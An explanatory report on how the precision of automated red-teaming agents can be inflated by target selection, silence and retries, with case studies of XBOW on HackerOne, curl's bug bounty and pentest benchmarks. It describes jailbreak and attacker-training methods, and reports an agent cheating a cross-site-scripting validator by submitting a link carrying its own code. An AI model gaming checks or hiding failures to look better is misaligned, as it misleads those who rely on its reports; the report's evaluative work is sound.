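# Designing track records for automated red-teaming agents that cannot be inflated by picking easy targets

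## How target choice and silence raise a red-teaming agent's precision

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws before somebody hostile does. A red-teaming agent is an AI system that works largely on its own to devise attacks on a target, run them and report the flaws it finds. The target may be a website, an operating system, a car's firmware or another AI model. Each reported flaw is a finding, and a verifier (a person, a program or a second model) decides whether it is valid. People who build, buy or rely on such agents want a number that sums up how good they are, and an obvious candidate is precision, the share of findings that prove valid.

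An agent can raise its precision without getting better at finding flaws. It can attack only the targets it is likely to break, or withhold every finding it has doubts about.

### From a target to a verified finding

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, describe a five-phase workflow that they used on the Linux kernel, Apple's XNU kernel, Windows drivers, firmware and web applications. The agent first studies where input enters the target, how the components fit together and which open-source libraries the target uses. It then narrows the search to the kinds of flaw the target is likely to have and the code most worth reading. Next it forms hypotheses that specific pieces of code will misbehave under specific inputs, often with a script that should trigger the fault. It tests these hypotheses, for instance by running the script against a copy of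 the target, and discards or revises the ones that fail. Those that pass can go into a report or a patch, or serve as one step in a larger attack.

Attacks on language models work in much the same way. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) mutate a curated set of prompts into many candidate attacks, send those to the model and score the responses with automated detectors.

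A list of findings omits most of what a red-teaming agent does during a run. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) reports on 300 runs in which one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, looked for flaws in open-source projects. On average, a run formed 32 hypotheses and began to verify 24, and the agents abandoned 63% of the verifications they began. Dropping a bad lead is good practice, but a reader who sees two valid findings cannot tell whether the agent had three leads or thirty.

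A track record is for people who did not watch the agent work, and they use it to answer different questions. A maintainer can use precision to judge roughly whether the agent's next report is worth spending an afternoon on. Precision is little help to a buyer who wants to know which of two agents would find more in the buyer's own system. It is no help to an owner whose system the agent attacked without reporting anything, and who wants to know whether that silence means the system is safe.

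### What each measure counts

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | valid findings | all findings reported |
| Recall | valid findings | all flaws known to be present |
| Attack success rate | successful attacks | attacks attempted, or goals attempted when several tries count as one |
| Coverage | assigned targets on which the agent commits to an answer | all assigned targets |

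Abstention means reporting nothing on a target, and it lowers coverage.

Precision is the share of an agent's reports that are correct, while attack success rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. An agent that attacks 100 systems, breaks into 10 and reports only those 10 has a precision of 100% and an attack success rate of 10%. Recall is harder to measure than either, because someone has to know how many flaws there were.

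An "attempt" can mean either a goal or a single attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine research on jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They point out that the published success rate is usually the share of goals met rather than the share of attacks that worked, and a single goal may have taken hundreds of attacks.

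A red-teaming agent's precision can also measure something other than its attacks. Jang Bahadur, Dhar and Nigam (2025), in *GenAI Security*, report a precision of 0.995 and a recall of 0.975 for what they call a red teaming agent. They had the agent sort about 16,000 ready-made prompts into prompt injections (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions) and harmless prompts. They say they used this task as a proxy because they lacked a good way to score attacks that the agent wrote itself. The base rate of injections was about 78%, so a program that labelled every prompt an injection would have had a precision of 0.78.

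Statisticians have studied systems that may decline to answer since at least 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out the best tradeoff between making errors and rejecting cases, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Researchers now usually report two numbers: coverage, and the share of given answers that are wrong. If each answer is a finding, precision is one minus that share. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) objects to studies that publish only accuracy over answered questions, because that figure omits the coverage lost to abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the error rate of a system that always abstains is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. If that system then reports one finding that is sure to be correct, its error rate becomes 0%.

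### The arithmetic of inflation

Take a population of targets. For each target, let s be the chance that the agent attempts it, and p the chance that the agent succeeds if it does. Assume for now that every attempt ends in exactly one report, so that precision and attack success rate coincide. Expected successes are the sum of s × p over all targets and expected attempts are the sum of s. Over a long record the observed rate therefore settles at

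observed rate = mean(s × p) / mean(s)

The covariance of s and p is, by definition, mean(s × p) − mean(s) × mean(p). Substituting it gives

observed rate = mean(p) + Cov(s, p) / mean(s)

Here mean(p) is the agent's skill across the whole population, the score it would get if it had to attempt every target. The other term is the contribution of target selection. It is zero when all targets are equally hard, or when the agent is equally likely to attempt each one, even if that likelihood is low. An agent that attacks a random tenth of the list therefore gets a noisier score but not an inflated one. The term is positive whenever the agent tends to attempt targets where success is likely. Because the covariance is divided by mean(s), a given covariance raises the score more for an agent that attempts few targets.

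Suppose there are 100 targets, 50 easy ones with p = 0.9 and 50 hard ones with p = 0.1. An agent that attempts all of them expects 45 + 5 = 50 successes, a rate of 50%. If the same agent skips the hard targets, it expects 45 successes in 50 attempts, a rate of 90%. The covariance of p and s is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, and mean(s) is 0.5, so 0.20 / 0.5 accounts for the whole gain of 40 points. The agent is no more skilled, and it finds five fewer flaws. A partial preference for easy targets also raises the rate, to 74% if the agent attempts 80% of the easy targets and 20% of the hard ones.

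The same term can lower a good agent's precision. Suppose a second agent, B, is better than the agent above (A) on both kinds of target, with p = 0.95 on easy targets and p = 0.4 on hard ones, but B's operators send it mostly to hard targets.

| Agent and choice of targets | Attempts | Expected successes | Observed rate | Rate if it attempted all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, everything | 50 easy, 50 hard | 50 | 50% | 50% |
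| A, easy half only | 50 easy | 45 | 90% | 50% |
| B, mostly hard | 10 easy, 40 hard | 25.5 | 51% | 67.5% |

B is four times as good as A on the targets that A struggles with, but a ranking by observed rate places B 39 points behind A.

Survey statisticians know this formula as nonresponse bias. The targets an agent skips correspond to households that don't respond to a survey. Tourangeau, in *Science and survey management*, gives Bethlehem's (1988) version, in which the error in a survey average is approximately the covariance between people's readiness to respond and what the survey measures, divided by their average readiness to respond. He also warns that concentrating fieldwork on the people who are easiest to reach may make the sample less representative, because it adds more of the same kinds of people. This warning applies directly to an agent's choice of targets.

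### Four ways to inflate a record

An agent may drift into **choosing easy targets** without anyone planning it. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five language models played a game about brewing potions. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions and guesses its recipe, having seen whether it takes two ingredients or four. After 144 free turns, the players took a surprise test on all the potions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose the two-ingredient potions more often than the 175 human players did. GPT-5 and Qwen3 beat the human average of 40% while they picked their own goals, but their success rates dropped significantly when the test assigned the goals. The human average on the test was 64%. Nothing in the game explicitly rewarded a high success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not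 show this pattern, newer models may behave differently, and the potion game is very different from software, so the study is evidence that models can drift toward easy targets, but not that red-teaming agents do.

An agent can **choose easy kinds of flaw** even when someone else fixes the list of targets. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker model on a fixed set of 96 harmful requests and rewarded it only for success. In three runs, attacks that framed the request as a hypothetical rose from 7 to 8% of all attacks to 41, 62 and 74%. In a separate run, the share of test requests that succeeded on the first attack rose from 4% to 96%, while the spread among attacks on the same request shrank to 55% of its original value. New attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the rest,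 so rewarding success can push the attacker toward repeating them. The attacks also narrowed when the model under attack never changed. Tava does not claim a single cause, and ran each new experimental condition only once.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning made the attacker more effective, but the untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. An extra reward for variety helped in some runs and ruined others. Sometimes the narrowing is deliberate. The system in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) has an "exploit" mode that takes a weakness that has already produced a break and tries it on another case in the same category. This is a sensible way to understand a weakness, but counting each variant as a separate finding inflates the results. Wei and colleagues therefore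 require a set of attacks to meet a minimum level of diversity and cover a minimum number of threat categories before it qualifies.

**Staying silent when unsure** raises precision through the same identity, with s now the chance that the agent reports on a target and p the chance that the report is valid. Suppose agent A attacks all 100 targets but reports nothing on the hard half, where it expects nine in ten reports to be invalid. Its precision is 90%, the same as if it had skipped those targets. An accurate log of attempts would reveal the silence, because it would show 45 valid findings from 100 attempts, but it would not expose an agent that never attacked the hard half.

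**Retrying until something works** raises the attack success rate when many tries count as one. If a single try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Making 22 tries at each of A's hard targets would raise its success rate on them from 10% to 90%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak technique, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model with a reputation for caution, and sampled 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Retrying also inflates precision if the agent reports only the try that worked, and it magnifies a verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of failures, it will accept at least one of 50 independent failed tries 64% of the time.

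Very little of this requires bad faith. Training on success alone can be enough to narrow the attacks, and a developer who tunes a confidence threshold to maximise precision will cause silence even without intending to. The preference for easy targets can come from the agent or from operators who want good quarterly results. Any search involves retrying, and although a person has to decide to publish fifty tries as one, they often do so innocently. Only the last stage, when someone who has seen the results removes the failures from the list or leaves out the number of tries, is hard to do unintentionally.

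### What selectivity is good for

An agent should not report everything it finds. Bajaj and colleagues found that most of the hypotheses their agents produced for Windows drivers were false positives. On about 25 web applications, the agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a script that supposedly demonstrated it. A second round of automated triage halved the number, and when the researchers checked the rest by hand, many were still false. Some described attacks that worked only in a test environment. One reported a leak because a user could reach another user's data, but the application was meant to give both users access to it.

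Bug-bounty platforms pay outsiders for valid reports. *MobileCybench* (2026) cites platforms where submissions have more than doubled since early 2026, and programmes that have paused payouts in response. With agents, writing a report takes little work compared with reviewing it, so reviewers benefit from an agent that withholds reports that are probably invalid.

In the example of the 100 targets, A's higher precision comes with fewer valid findings. When A reports on everything, the reviewer reads 100 reports and gets 50 valid findings. When A reports only on the easy half, the reviewer reads 50 reports and gets 45. The other 50 reports contain 5 valid findings, so the reviewer must read ten reports for each one. A volunteer who maintains a small library might reasonably skip those reports, but a bank would be foolish to skip them if one of the five flaws gives access to its payment system.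 The right amount of silence therefore depends on how much work it takes to review a report and how much harm a missed flaw could do, and the agent's precision includes neither. Later sections cover scoring rules that penalize wrong answers.

A reviewer who sees a precision of 90% can expect nine reports in ten to hold up, as long as the agent keeps choosing what to test and what to report as it has. It would be a mistake to treat that 90% as a measure of skill, or to expect the same precision when a customer assigns the agent a system it would not have picked. Publishing coverage next to precision would expose much of the problem, but calculating coverage requires a list of assigned targets, and an agent that searches the open internet for bugs has no such list.

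## XBOW on HackerOne: a ranking earned on self-chosen targets

HackerOne is a bug-bounty platform where companies run programmes that list the websites and apps outsiders may attack. Many programmes pay a bounty for a valid report, while others, known as vulnerability disclosure programmes, accept reports without paying. Participants choose which of the listed targets to attack. In June 2025 an AI agent built by the start-up XBOW took first place in the platform's US ranking. XBOW published enough figures for outsiders to check part of that record, but not enough to show how much of it was due to the choice of targets.

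### How HackerOne keeps score

A new account starts with 100 reputation points. HackerOne's *Reputation* page lists how many points each report outcome adds or subtracts, and its *Report States* page explains those outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | The company accepts the flaw as real, or has fixed it | +7 |
| Duplicate | Somebody reported the flaw earlier, or the company already knew of it | +2, 0 or −5 |
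| Informative | The report is accurate but calls for no action | 0 |
| Not applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible flaw | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no legitimate flaw, or is abusive | −10 |

A duplicate report earns 2 points if the company later fixes the flaw and the earlier report was not yet public. It earns nothing if the company had already fixed the flaw, and the reporter loses 5 points if the earlier report was public or was marked "not applicable". Reporters can also withdraw a report without losing points before the company triages it.

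A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's average bounty. A bounty at least one standard deviation above that average adds 50, and any other above-average bounty adds 25.

These numbers determine when it is better not to submit a report. Suppose a report to an unpaid programme will end as either accepted or "not applicable", and the chance of acceptance is p. Its expected value is 7p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 5/12, or about 42%. If acceptance also brings the smallest bounty award, the threshold drops to 23%. If the worst likely outcome is "informative", any chance of acceptance makes the report worth sending. HackerOne intended some of this leniency. In *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements*, johnk lists peace of mind about reports that end as "informative" among the aims of an earlier revision of the rules.

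HackerOne also publishes two averages, Signal and Impact. According to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, Signal is the average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, ignoring duplicate, informative and withdrawn reports. If the remaining reports are all either accepted or "not applicable", Signal is precision on a different scale (12 × precision − 5). According to Node.js' *HackerOne Signal Requirement*, the software project asks established reporters for a Signal of at least 1.0, which by this formula means that half of the counted reports were valid. But a reporter with 20 accepted reports and 100 informative ones has the maximum Signal of 7, even though reviewers had to read six reports for each one they could use. Impact represents severity and is the average number of points per bounty, from 0 to 50.

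The main ranking uses reputation, a running total, rather than either average, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards* page. Someone with 300 accepted reports in unpaid programmes and 200 "not applicable" ones gains 1,100 points, while a specialist with 15 accepted reports that all earned the top bounty award gains 855. HackerOne conceded in *Expanding Reputation*, the post that introduced Signal and Impact, that reputation alone occasionally obscured quality in favour of quantity.

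A participant who spends a month on a bank's login system and finds nothing loses no points, and the record doesn't show the attempt. It doesn't show the target's difficulty either. An accepted report earns 7 points whether the flaw was in a forgotten test server or in a system that hundreds of people had already attacked. When awarding points for bounties, HackerOne compares each payment only with others from the same programme, so the best finding on an easy target can earn the same 50 points as the best finding on a hardened one.

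### How XBOW chose what to attack

XBOW tested its agent first on security puzzles, then on 104 scenarios of its own, and then on open-source web applications. It moved to HackerOne to try the agent on real production systems. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the agent as fully autonomous, needing no human input, but it also describes a good deal of human work on choosing targets.

HackerOne offered hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than XBOW had the resources to attack, even though the company concentrated on particular kinds of flaw. XBOW used language models and staff to turn the programmes' written rules into a database. They made some mistakes, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. Software then looked for subdomains of the permitted websites and scored each site on its appearance, its firewalls, its login forms, the number of pages and functions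 the agent could reach, and the technology behind it. XBOW said the purpose was to prioritize targets that would "maximize our return on investment".

That is a sensible way to run a start-up, but it makes the record hard to interpret. The score probably favoured easier sites, because a site where the agent is likely to succeed offers a better return, all else equal. The covariance identity shows how such a preference raises the observed success rate. But a site can also offer a good return because its flaws are serious. XBOW did not publish the score's weights, so an outsider cannot tell whether a firewall counted for or against a site.

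XBOW also grouped sites that had similar content or looked alike in screenshots, because a flaw in one copy of a site is likely to exist in the others. The company did this to save effort, but such grouping would also help evaluators avoid counting one flaw repeatedly in a track record.

### What the validators checked, and what people checked

In his talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt uses a medical example to explain why automatic checks are needed. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, only about 1% of the people who test positive have the disease, because the errors among the healthy far outnumber the real cases. Exploitable flaws are rare too, so a model that merely judges whether a suspected flaw is real will produce mostly false alarms. Dolan-Gavitt therefore recommends that the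 agent supply evidence and that ordinary, non-AI code check it. XBOW calls these checks validators, though it says some of them use a language model.

The check depends on the type of flaw. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. The agent submits a link, and the validator opens it in an automated browser to see whether the code runs on the right site. For SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a site's database, the agent supplies two requests, one that should make the database wait one second and one that should make it wait five. The validator sends both and times the responses.

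The most reliable validators use a canary, a random string hidden where an outsider should not be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, it must have got in. But planting a canary usually requires the owner's help, and XBOW attacked its HackerOne targets as an outsider, so it had to use checks that need no cooperation. Dolan-Gavitt says some of these give somewhat more false positives.

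The agent also found ways to cheat. One validator for cross-site scripting did not check what kind of link it received, so the agent submitted a link that contained the code itself and never touched the target. Other errors come from intended features that look like flaws. Some home storage devices let users read any file by design, so an agent that reads one has not found a flaw. Requiring stricter evidence reduces false positives but makes the validator miss more real flaws. For example, a validator that accepts one well-known system file as proof is easier to fool than one that demands a script able to fetch any file, but an agent that has found a real flaw may fail to write the script.

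Validators can therefore influence which kinds of flaw enter the record. Dolan-Gavitt says that flaws in business logic, such as a refund process that customers can abuse, are inherently difficult to validate automatically. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws agents like XBOW find are relatively easy to test for and confirm with software (*Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*).

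After the validators ran, XBOW's security team reviewed every report before filing it, because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required this. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that people also give the agent a web address to start from and sometimes login details. He put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the kind of flaw. The agent may well have carried out the attacks alone, but its HackerOne record also reflects the work of XBOW's staff.

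### Testing the claim that companies confirmed every report

XBOW says it filed nearly 1,060 reports and that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue, but its own status counts contradict the second claim. Companies had resolved 130 reports and triaged 303, while 33 were new and 125 awaited the companies' review. Another 208 were duplicates, 209 were informative and 36 were "not applicable". These counts total 1,044, and XBOW does not explain the small gap. All the figures come from XBOW, and most of the reports are not public.

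The companies concerned had given no final verdict on at least 158 reports, so they could not have confirmed them. The 36 "not applicable" reports had failed, although XBOW's staff had withdrawn most of them. The informative reports are harder to judge, because XBOW says that many described flaws in other companies' products or types of flaw that the programme excluded. Such flaws can be real, but the company had said in advance that it did not want reports of them.

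The precision depends heavily on how one treats these groups:

| Reports counted | What counts as valid | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,044 | Resolved and triaged | 41% |
| The 886 that were neither new nor pending | Resolved and triaged | 49% |
| The same 886 | Resolved, triaged and duplicates | 72% |
| The same 886, without duplicates, informative and withdrawn reports | Resolved and triaged | at least 96% |

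The last row follows HackerOne's exclusions for Signal. The third is generous, because a duplicate may repeat an invalid report. The second row is the most useful for a maintainer who wants to know how many reports will lead to a fix, but even that is optimistic, because XBOW says that most of the triaged reports went to unpaid programmes that acknowledged the problem but did not resolve it.

### Volume, easy programmes and the case for live targets

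Critics objected that an agent could top the ranking by filing many modest reports to programmes that attract few skilled people. One commenter on Hacker News called HackerOne a numbers game, writing that most programmes pay little and do not attract the industry's top talent. A target that few experts have examined is likely to have more easy flaws left.

*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026) reports that XBOW's profile showed less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024, well below what professionals earn. Its author, a former security researcher, also passes on a colleague's observation that cross-site scripting accounted for 90% of XBOW's score. That figure is second-hand, and the author is building a competing company, but HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins similarly told CyberScoop that XBOW resembled hunters who solve many small bugs, with a score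 of around 17. CyberScoop calls this a reputation score, but the number fits the 0-to-50 scale of Impact, where a bounty at or slightly below a programme's average earns 15 points.

XBOW's figures show a somewhat better mix. Over 90 days, companies rated 54 of its reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so a third were high or critical. One finding was a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks VPN product that affected more than 2,000 hosts. A commenter on Hacker News, apparently from XBOW, said the agent found a lot of cross-site scripting because it is a very common flaw. The 208 duplicates also suggest that XBOW didn't work only where nobody else looked, since somebody else had usually found those flaws first.

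XBOW's main reply is that the alternatives were less realistic. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, calls the company's earlier benchmarks artificial and notes that open-source web applications are typically smaller and simpler than production systems. HackerOne offered thousands of real, defended targets, and outside companies judged the findings. In August 2025, Waisman, XBOW's head of security, announced that the agent had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter and that XBOW would stop trying to climb the ranking.

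This is a good argument for live targets. A developer cannot tune an agent to a live system's answer key, because there isn't one, and the company that receives a report has no reason to flatter the sender. But the argument does not answer the objection about target selection. Even if production systems are harder than benchmarks on average, XBOW may have picked easier ones than average. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge dealt with selection directly by assigning the same code to every agent. XBOW has since faced a small test of this kind, in a comparison sponsored by a competitor. *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido*, a blog post by Pedhapati for another competitor, reports that 24 of XBOW's 25 findings on the assigned application held up. That suggests high precision on a target XBOW did not pick, but it is only one application.

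### The missing denominators

XBOW has not published how many sites its agent attacked on HackerOne or how many attacks it made on each, so outsiders cannot calculate an attack success rate. If each of the 433 accepted reports came from a different site, the agent could have succeeded on 43% of 1,000 sites or 0.4% of 100,000.

It is also unclear how many suspected flaws the validators rejected and how many more the staff discarded. Another Hacker News commenter asked in June 2025 how many the staff discarded, because that number determines how much of the record's precision comes from the agent. No one can calculate recall or coverage either, because there is no count of the flaws on those sites and no list of assigned targets.

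XBOW could have recorded its attempts, and it published some of this information for an earlier project, a scan of web applications from Docker Hub (a public library of packaged software). According to Dolan-Gavitt's talk, XBOW selected thousands of packages, planted canaries and attacked each package 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 issues. XBOW still chose the packages, but readers can see roughly how much effort went into the successes.

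### What HackerOne changed

On 5 August 2025 HackerOne announced that its leaderboard would separate individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives". Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW is a venture-funded company with several people, so comparing it with one person made little sense. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, he said that Signal and Impact would remain central. The split makes comparisons between competitors fairer, but the platform still does not count attempts that find nothing or adjust for target difficulty.

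A later record shows that an agent can rank high even when companies accept few of its reports. FireCompass, another vendor, reports in *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) that its agent placed third on a quarterly US leaderboard for businesses. The agent filed 150 reports from April to June, and companies accepted 19 of them, or 12.7%. Another 58 were duplicates. HackerOne has not verified these figures, but a vendor is unlikely to have invented such a low acceptance rate for a press release.

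Bug-bounty programmes have begun to use track records to decide who may report at all. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that submissions to bug-bounty platforms have grown 2.8 times since January 2025, while valid reports have grown 1.9 times, so the valid share has fallen by about a third. Programmes have responded with private access tiers and with limits on submissions that depend on the sender's track record. A good record may also improve later verdicts. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) found that reporters with a high reputation get more favourable outcomes even for reports nearly identical to those from low-reputation reporters. An agent that builds its reputation on easy targets could therefore have an advantage when it reports on harder ones.

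### curl, where a false report cost the sender nothing

Losing points deters only people who want to keep their account. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written reports. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had asked senders to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN's account of one of his talks. Bans failed because a banned sender could open a new account the next day.

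The project moved its security reports to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March 2026 without the reward money (daniel.haxx.se, *curl security moves again*, 2026). The false reports have since almost disappeared. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to the spring and says that recent reports, all of which involved AI, are typically accurate. Removing the money and better models may each have helped, but we can't separate their effects from the timing alone.

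The curl maintainers now have too many accurate reports about trivial problems. Since 26 October 2026 they have asked people to file low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. They close such reports as "informative" when people submit them through HackerOne (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*), so a real but minor flaw in curl now earns no reputation there.

In November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. A maintainer had enrolled the project, so Anthropic's system did not pick curl as an easy target. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix proposed in the remaining one would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities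 and 91% counting all real bugs. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability. Anthropic lost no points for the other 40 claims, though Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

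## Penetration-testing agents and the share of targets that are vulnerable

OSS-Scanner may have found so few vulnerabilities in curl partly because few are left after years of bug hunting. As with the rare disease in Dolan-Gavitt's example, precision falls when flaws are rare, even if the agent tells flawed code from sound code as well as ever. This complicates track records in penetration testing, where a person or an agent attacks a system with the owner's permission and reports the ways to break in.

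### Precision at different base rates

Suppose an agent examines many locations, such as the pages and input fields of a web application. Let b be the base rate, here the share of locations that contain a flaw. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the agent reports a flaw where there is one, and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports a flaw where there is none. A share b × d of all locations then produces a valid report, and a share (1 − b) × f produces a false one. By Bayes' rule,

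precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

An agent with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4% can expect these results from 1,000 locations:

| Base rate | Flawed locations | Valid reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 39.6 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 32 | 83% |
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 20 | 95% |

The agent is equally skilled in every row, so an operator can raise an agent's precision by sending it to neglected systems. Even a much better agent, with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, would reach only 49% precision on well-maintained systems where 1% of locations are flawed.

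Dividing valid reports by false ones gives a shorter version of the formula:

precision / (1 − precision) = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The ratio d/f, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is 20 for the agent in the table. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, plot the base rate against this ratio and draw contours through the combinations that give the same precision. On the 90% contour, the ratio is 9 when half the locations are flawed, 171 when 5% are and 891 when 1% are. To reach 90% precision, an agent that detects 80% of flaws could therefore raise false alarms at no more than 8.9% of sound locations when half of all locations are flawed, and at no more than 0.09% when 1% are.

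In practice d and f also vary between targets, since the flaws left in a hardened system are probably harder to detect. But publishing both rates would at least separate them from the base rate. Calculating f requires a count of sound locations, though, and in a real application nobody knows which locations are sound. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which tests tools that look for access-control flaws, partly avoids this problem by rerunning each tool after the developers have fixed a known flaw. If the tool still reports the flaw, that report is a false alarm. For artificial test suites, where the safe cases are known, the study also reports d minus f, a measure called Youden's J. The agent in the table has a J of 0.76 at every base rate.

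### Three applications with 108 known flaws

Many tests of penetration-testing agents record only whether the agent captured a flag, a secret string hidden in the target. These tests cannot measure precision because false reports do not affect the score. Conde (2026), in *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World*, says that improvements in controlled tests often failed to appear when the agent from his company, Ethiack, worked for real clients. Ethiack therefore developed its own evaluation method.

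*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three open-source web applications. Two, vuln-bank and paygoat, are practice applications with deliberate flaws, and the third, xben-090, comes from XBOW's own benchmark. Security researchers started with the published flaws and added others over repeated experiments, until they had 60 for vuln-bank, 28 for paygoat and 20 for xben-090.

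Because an agent may describe a known flaw in unfamiliar words, a language model, GPT 5.4 Mini, first compares each finding with every known flaw and may match it to several. An algorithm then picks the one-to-one pairing that credits the most findings. A finding that matched a flaw but was left unpaired counts as a duplicate, and one that matched nothing counts as a false positive. The researchers compared this procedure with human verdicts on 50 findings, half of them valid, and it got about one wrong on average. But the 25 valid findings all concerned different flaws, so the comparison did little to test how well the procedure recognises real duplicates.

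The main measures are precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. A variant, F0.5, gives precision more weight. The study also records severity, the variety of flaws, running time and cost. Duplicates do not lower precision, so an agent can report one flaw ten times without penalty, although a reviewer has to read all ten reports.

The researchers tested two open-source penetration-testing systems, Strix and PentAGI, with four language models each, and the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the nine set-ups attacked each target three times, starting from a fresh installation and knowing only its web address. These are the four with the highest F1, with some precision figures worked out from the differences in the paper:

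| Agent and model | Precision | Recall against Claude Code | F1 against Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | – | – |
| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 1.5 points lower | 4.4 points lower |
| PentAGI, GPT 5.4 | 82% | 15.4 points lower | 14.5 points lower |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 18.8 points lower | 16.8 points lower |

Strix has the highest precision of the four agents and the lowest F1 because it reported fewer findings. Target selection cannot explain this, since every agent attacked the same applications. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* points out that a leaderboard based on precision would put Strix first even though most of the attack surface went untested.

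Three runs are too few to settle close comparisons. The differences between Claude Code and PentAGI with Sonnet were not statistically significant on any measure, so their order could easily change. Ethiack also has a commercial interest in the method. The paper leaves out the company's own agent, Hackian, but Ethiack's later posts rank it first, with an F1 about 12 points above Claude Code's. Ethiack acknowledges that readers should distrust such a claim and has published the targets, answer key and scoring software.

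### False reports on xben-090 and missed flaws on vuln-bank

On xben-090, even set-ups that reported few findings tended to have a high share of false positives. Caution raises precision only when the findings an agent withholds are less likely to be valid than the ones it reports. Leaving xben-090 out of the evaluation would have made these cautious set-ups look better.

The study does not establish why xben-090 has this effect. A low base rate would produce it, but nobody can check this because the researchers did not count the locations without a vulnerability. Chance is a less likely explanation, at least for Claude Code, whose false positives built up in a broadly similar way in all three runs on the same target but differently across targets. A clean control would be an even harsher test because it contains no known flaw.

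Some of the false positives may also be real flaws missing from the answer key. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts periodically review unmatched findings, add the valid ones to the key and rescore earlier runs. Precision therefore depends partly on how much experts have reviewed, and recall covers only known flaws. Scores also depend on the version of the target. According to the documentation of the scoring software, Ethiack's *From Controlled to the Wild*, the developers of vuln-bank and paygoat have since added features that the answer key does not cover. A real flaw found in one of those features would count as a false positive.

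Vuln-bank has 60 known flaws, which makes it the most informative target for measuring recall. On a target with one flaw, an agent that finds it and stops has perfect precision and recall. If the agent finds six flaws in vuln-bank and stops, its precision is still 100%, but its recall is 10%. Even the strongest set-ups found only some of the flaws in a single run.

### Adding up repeated runs

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a second attack on the same target can uncover new flaws but also add new false reports. Suppose each run produces 10 valid findings and 4 false ones, a precision of 71%. After three runs with 12 different false reports in total, the combined precision is still 71% if the runs found 30 different flaws, but drops to 45% if they all found the same 10.

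Strix and PentAGI, both running Sonnet, differed in a similar way. When Conde and colleagues combined three runs of each, Strix's recall nearly doubled and its precision stayed comparatively high, which gave it the highest F0.5 of all set-ups. PentAGI's precision fell so far that its combined F0.5 was below its single-run average. Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* reports that 75% of the flaws PentAGI found on xben-090 appeared in all three runs, while Strix's runs overlapped much less.

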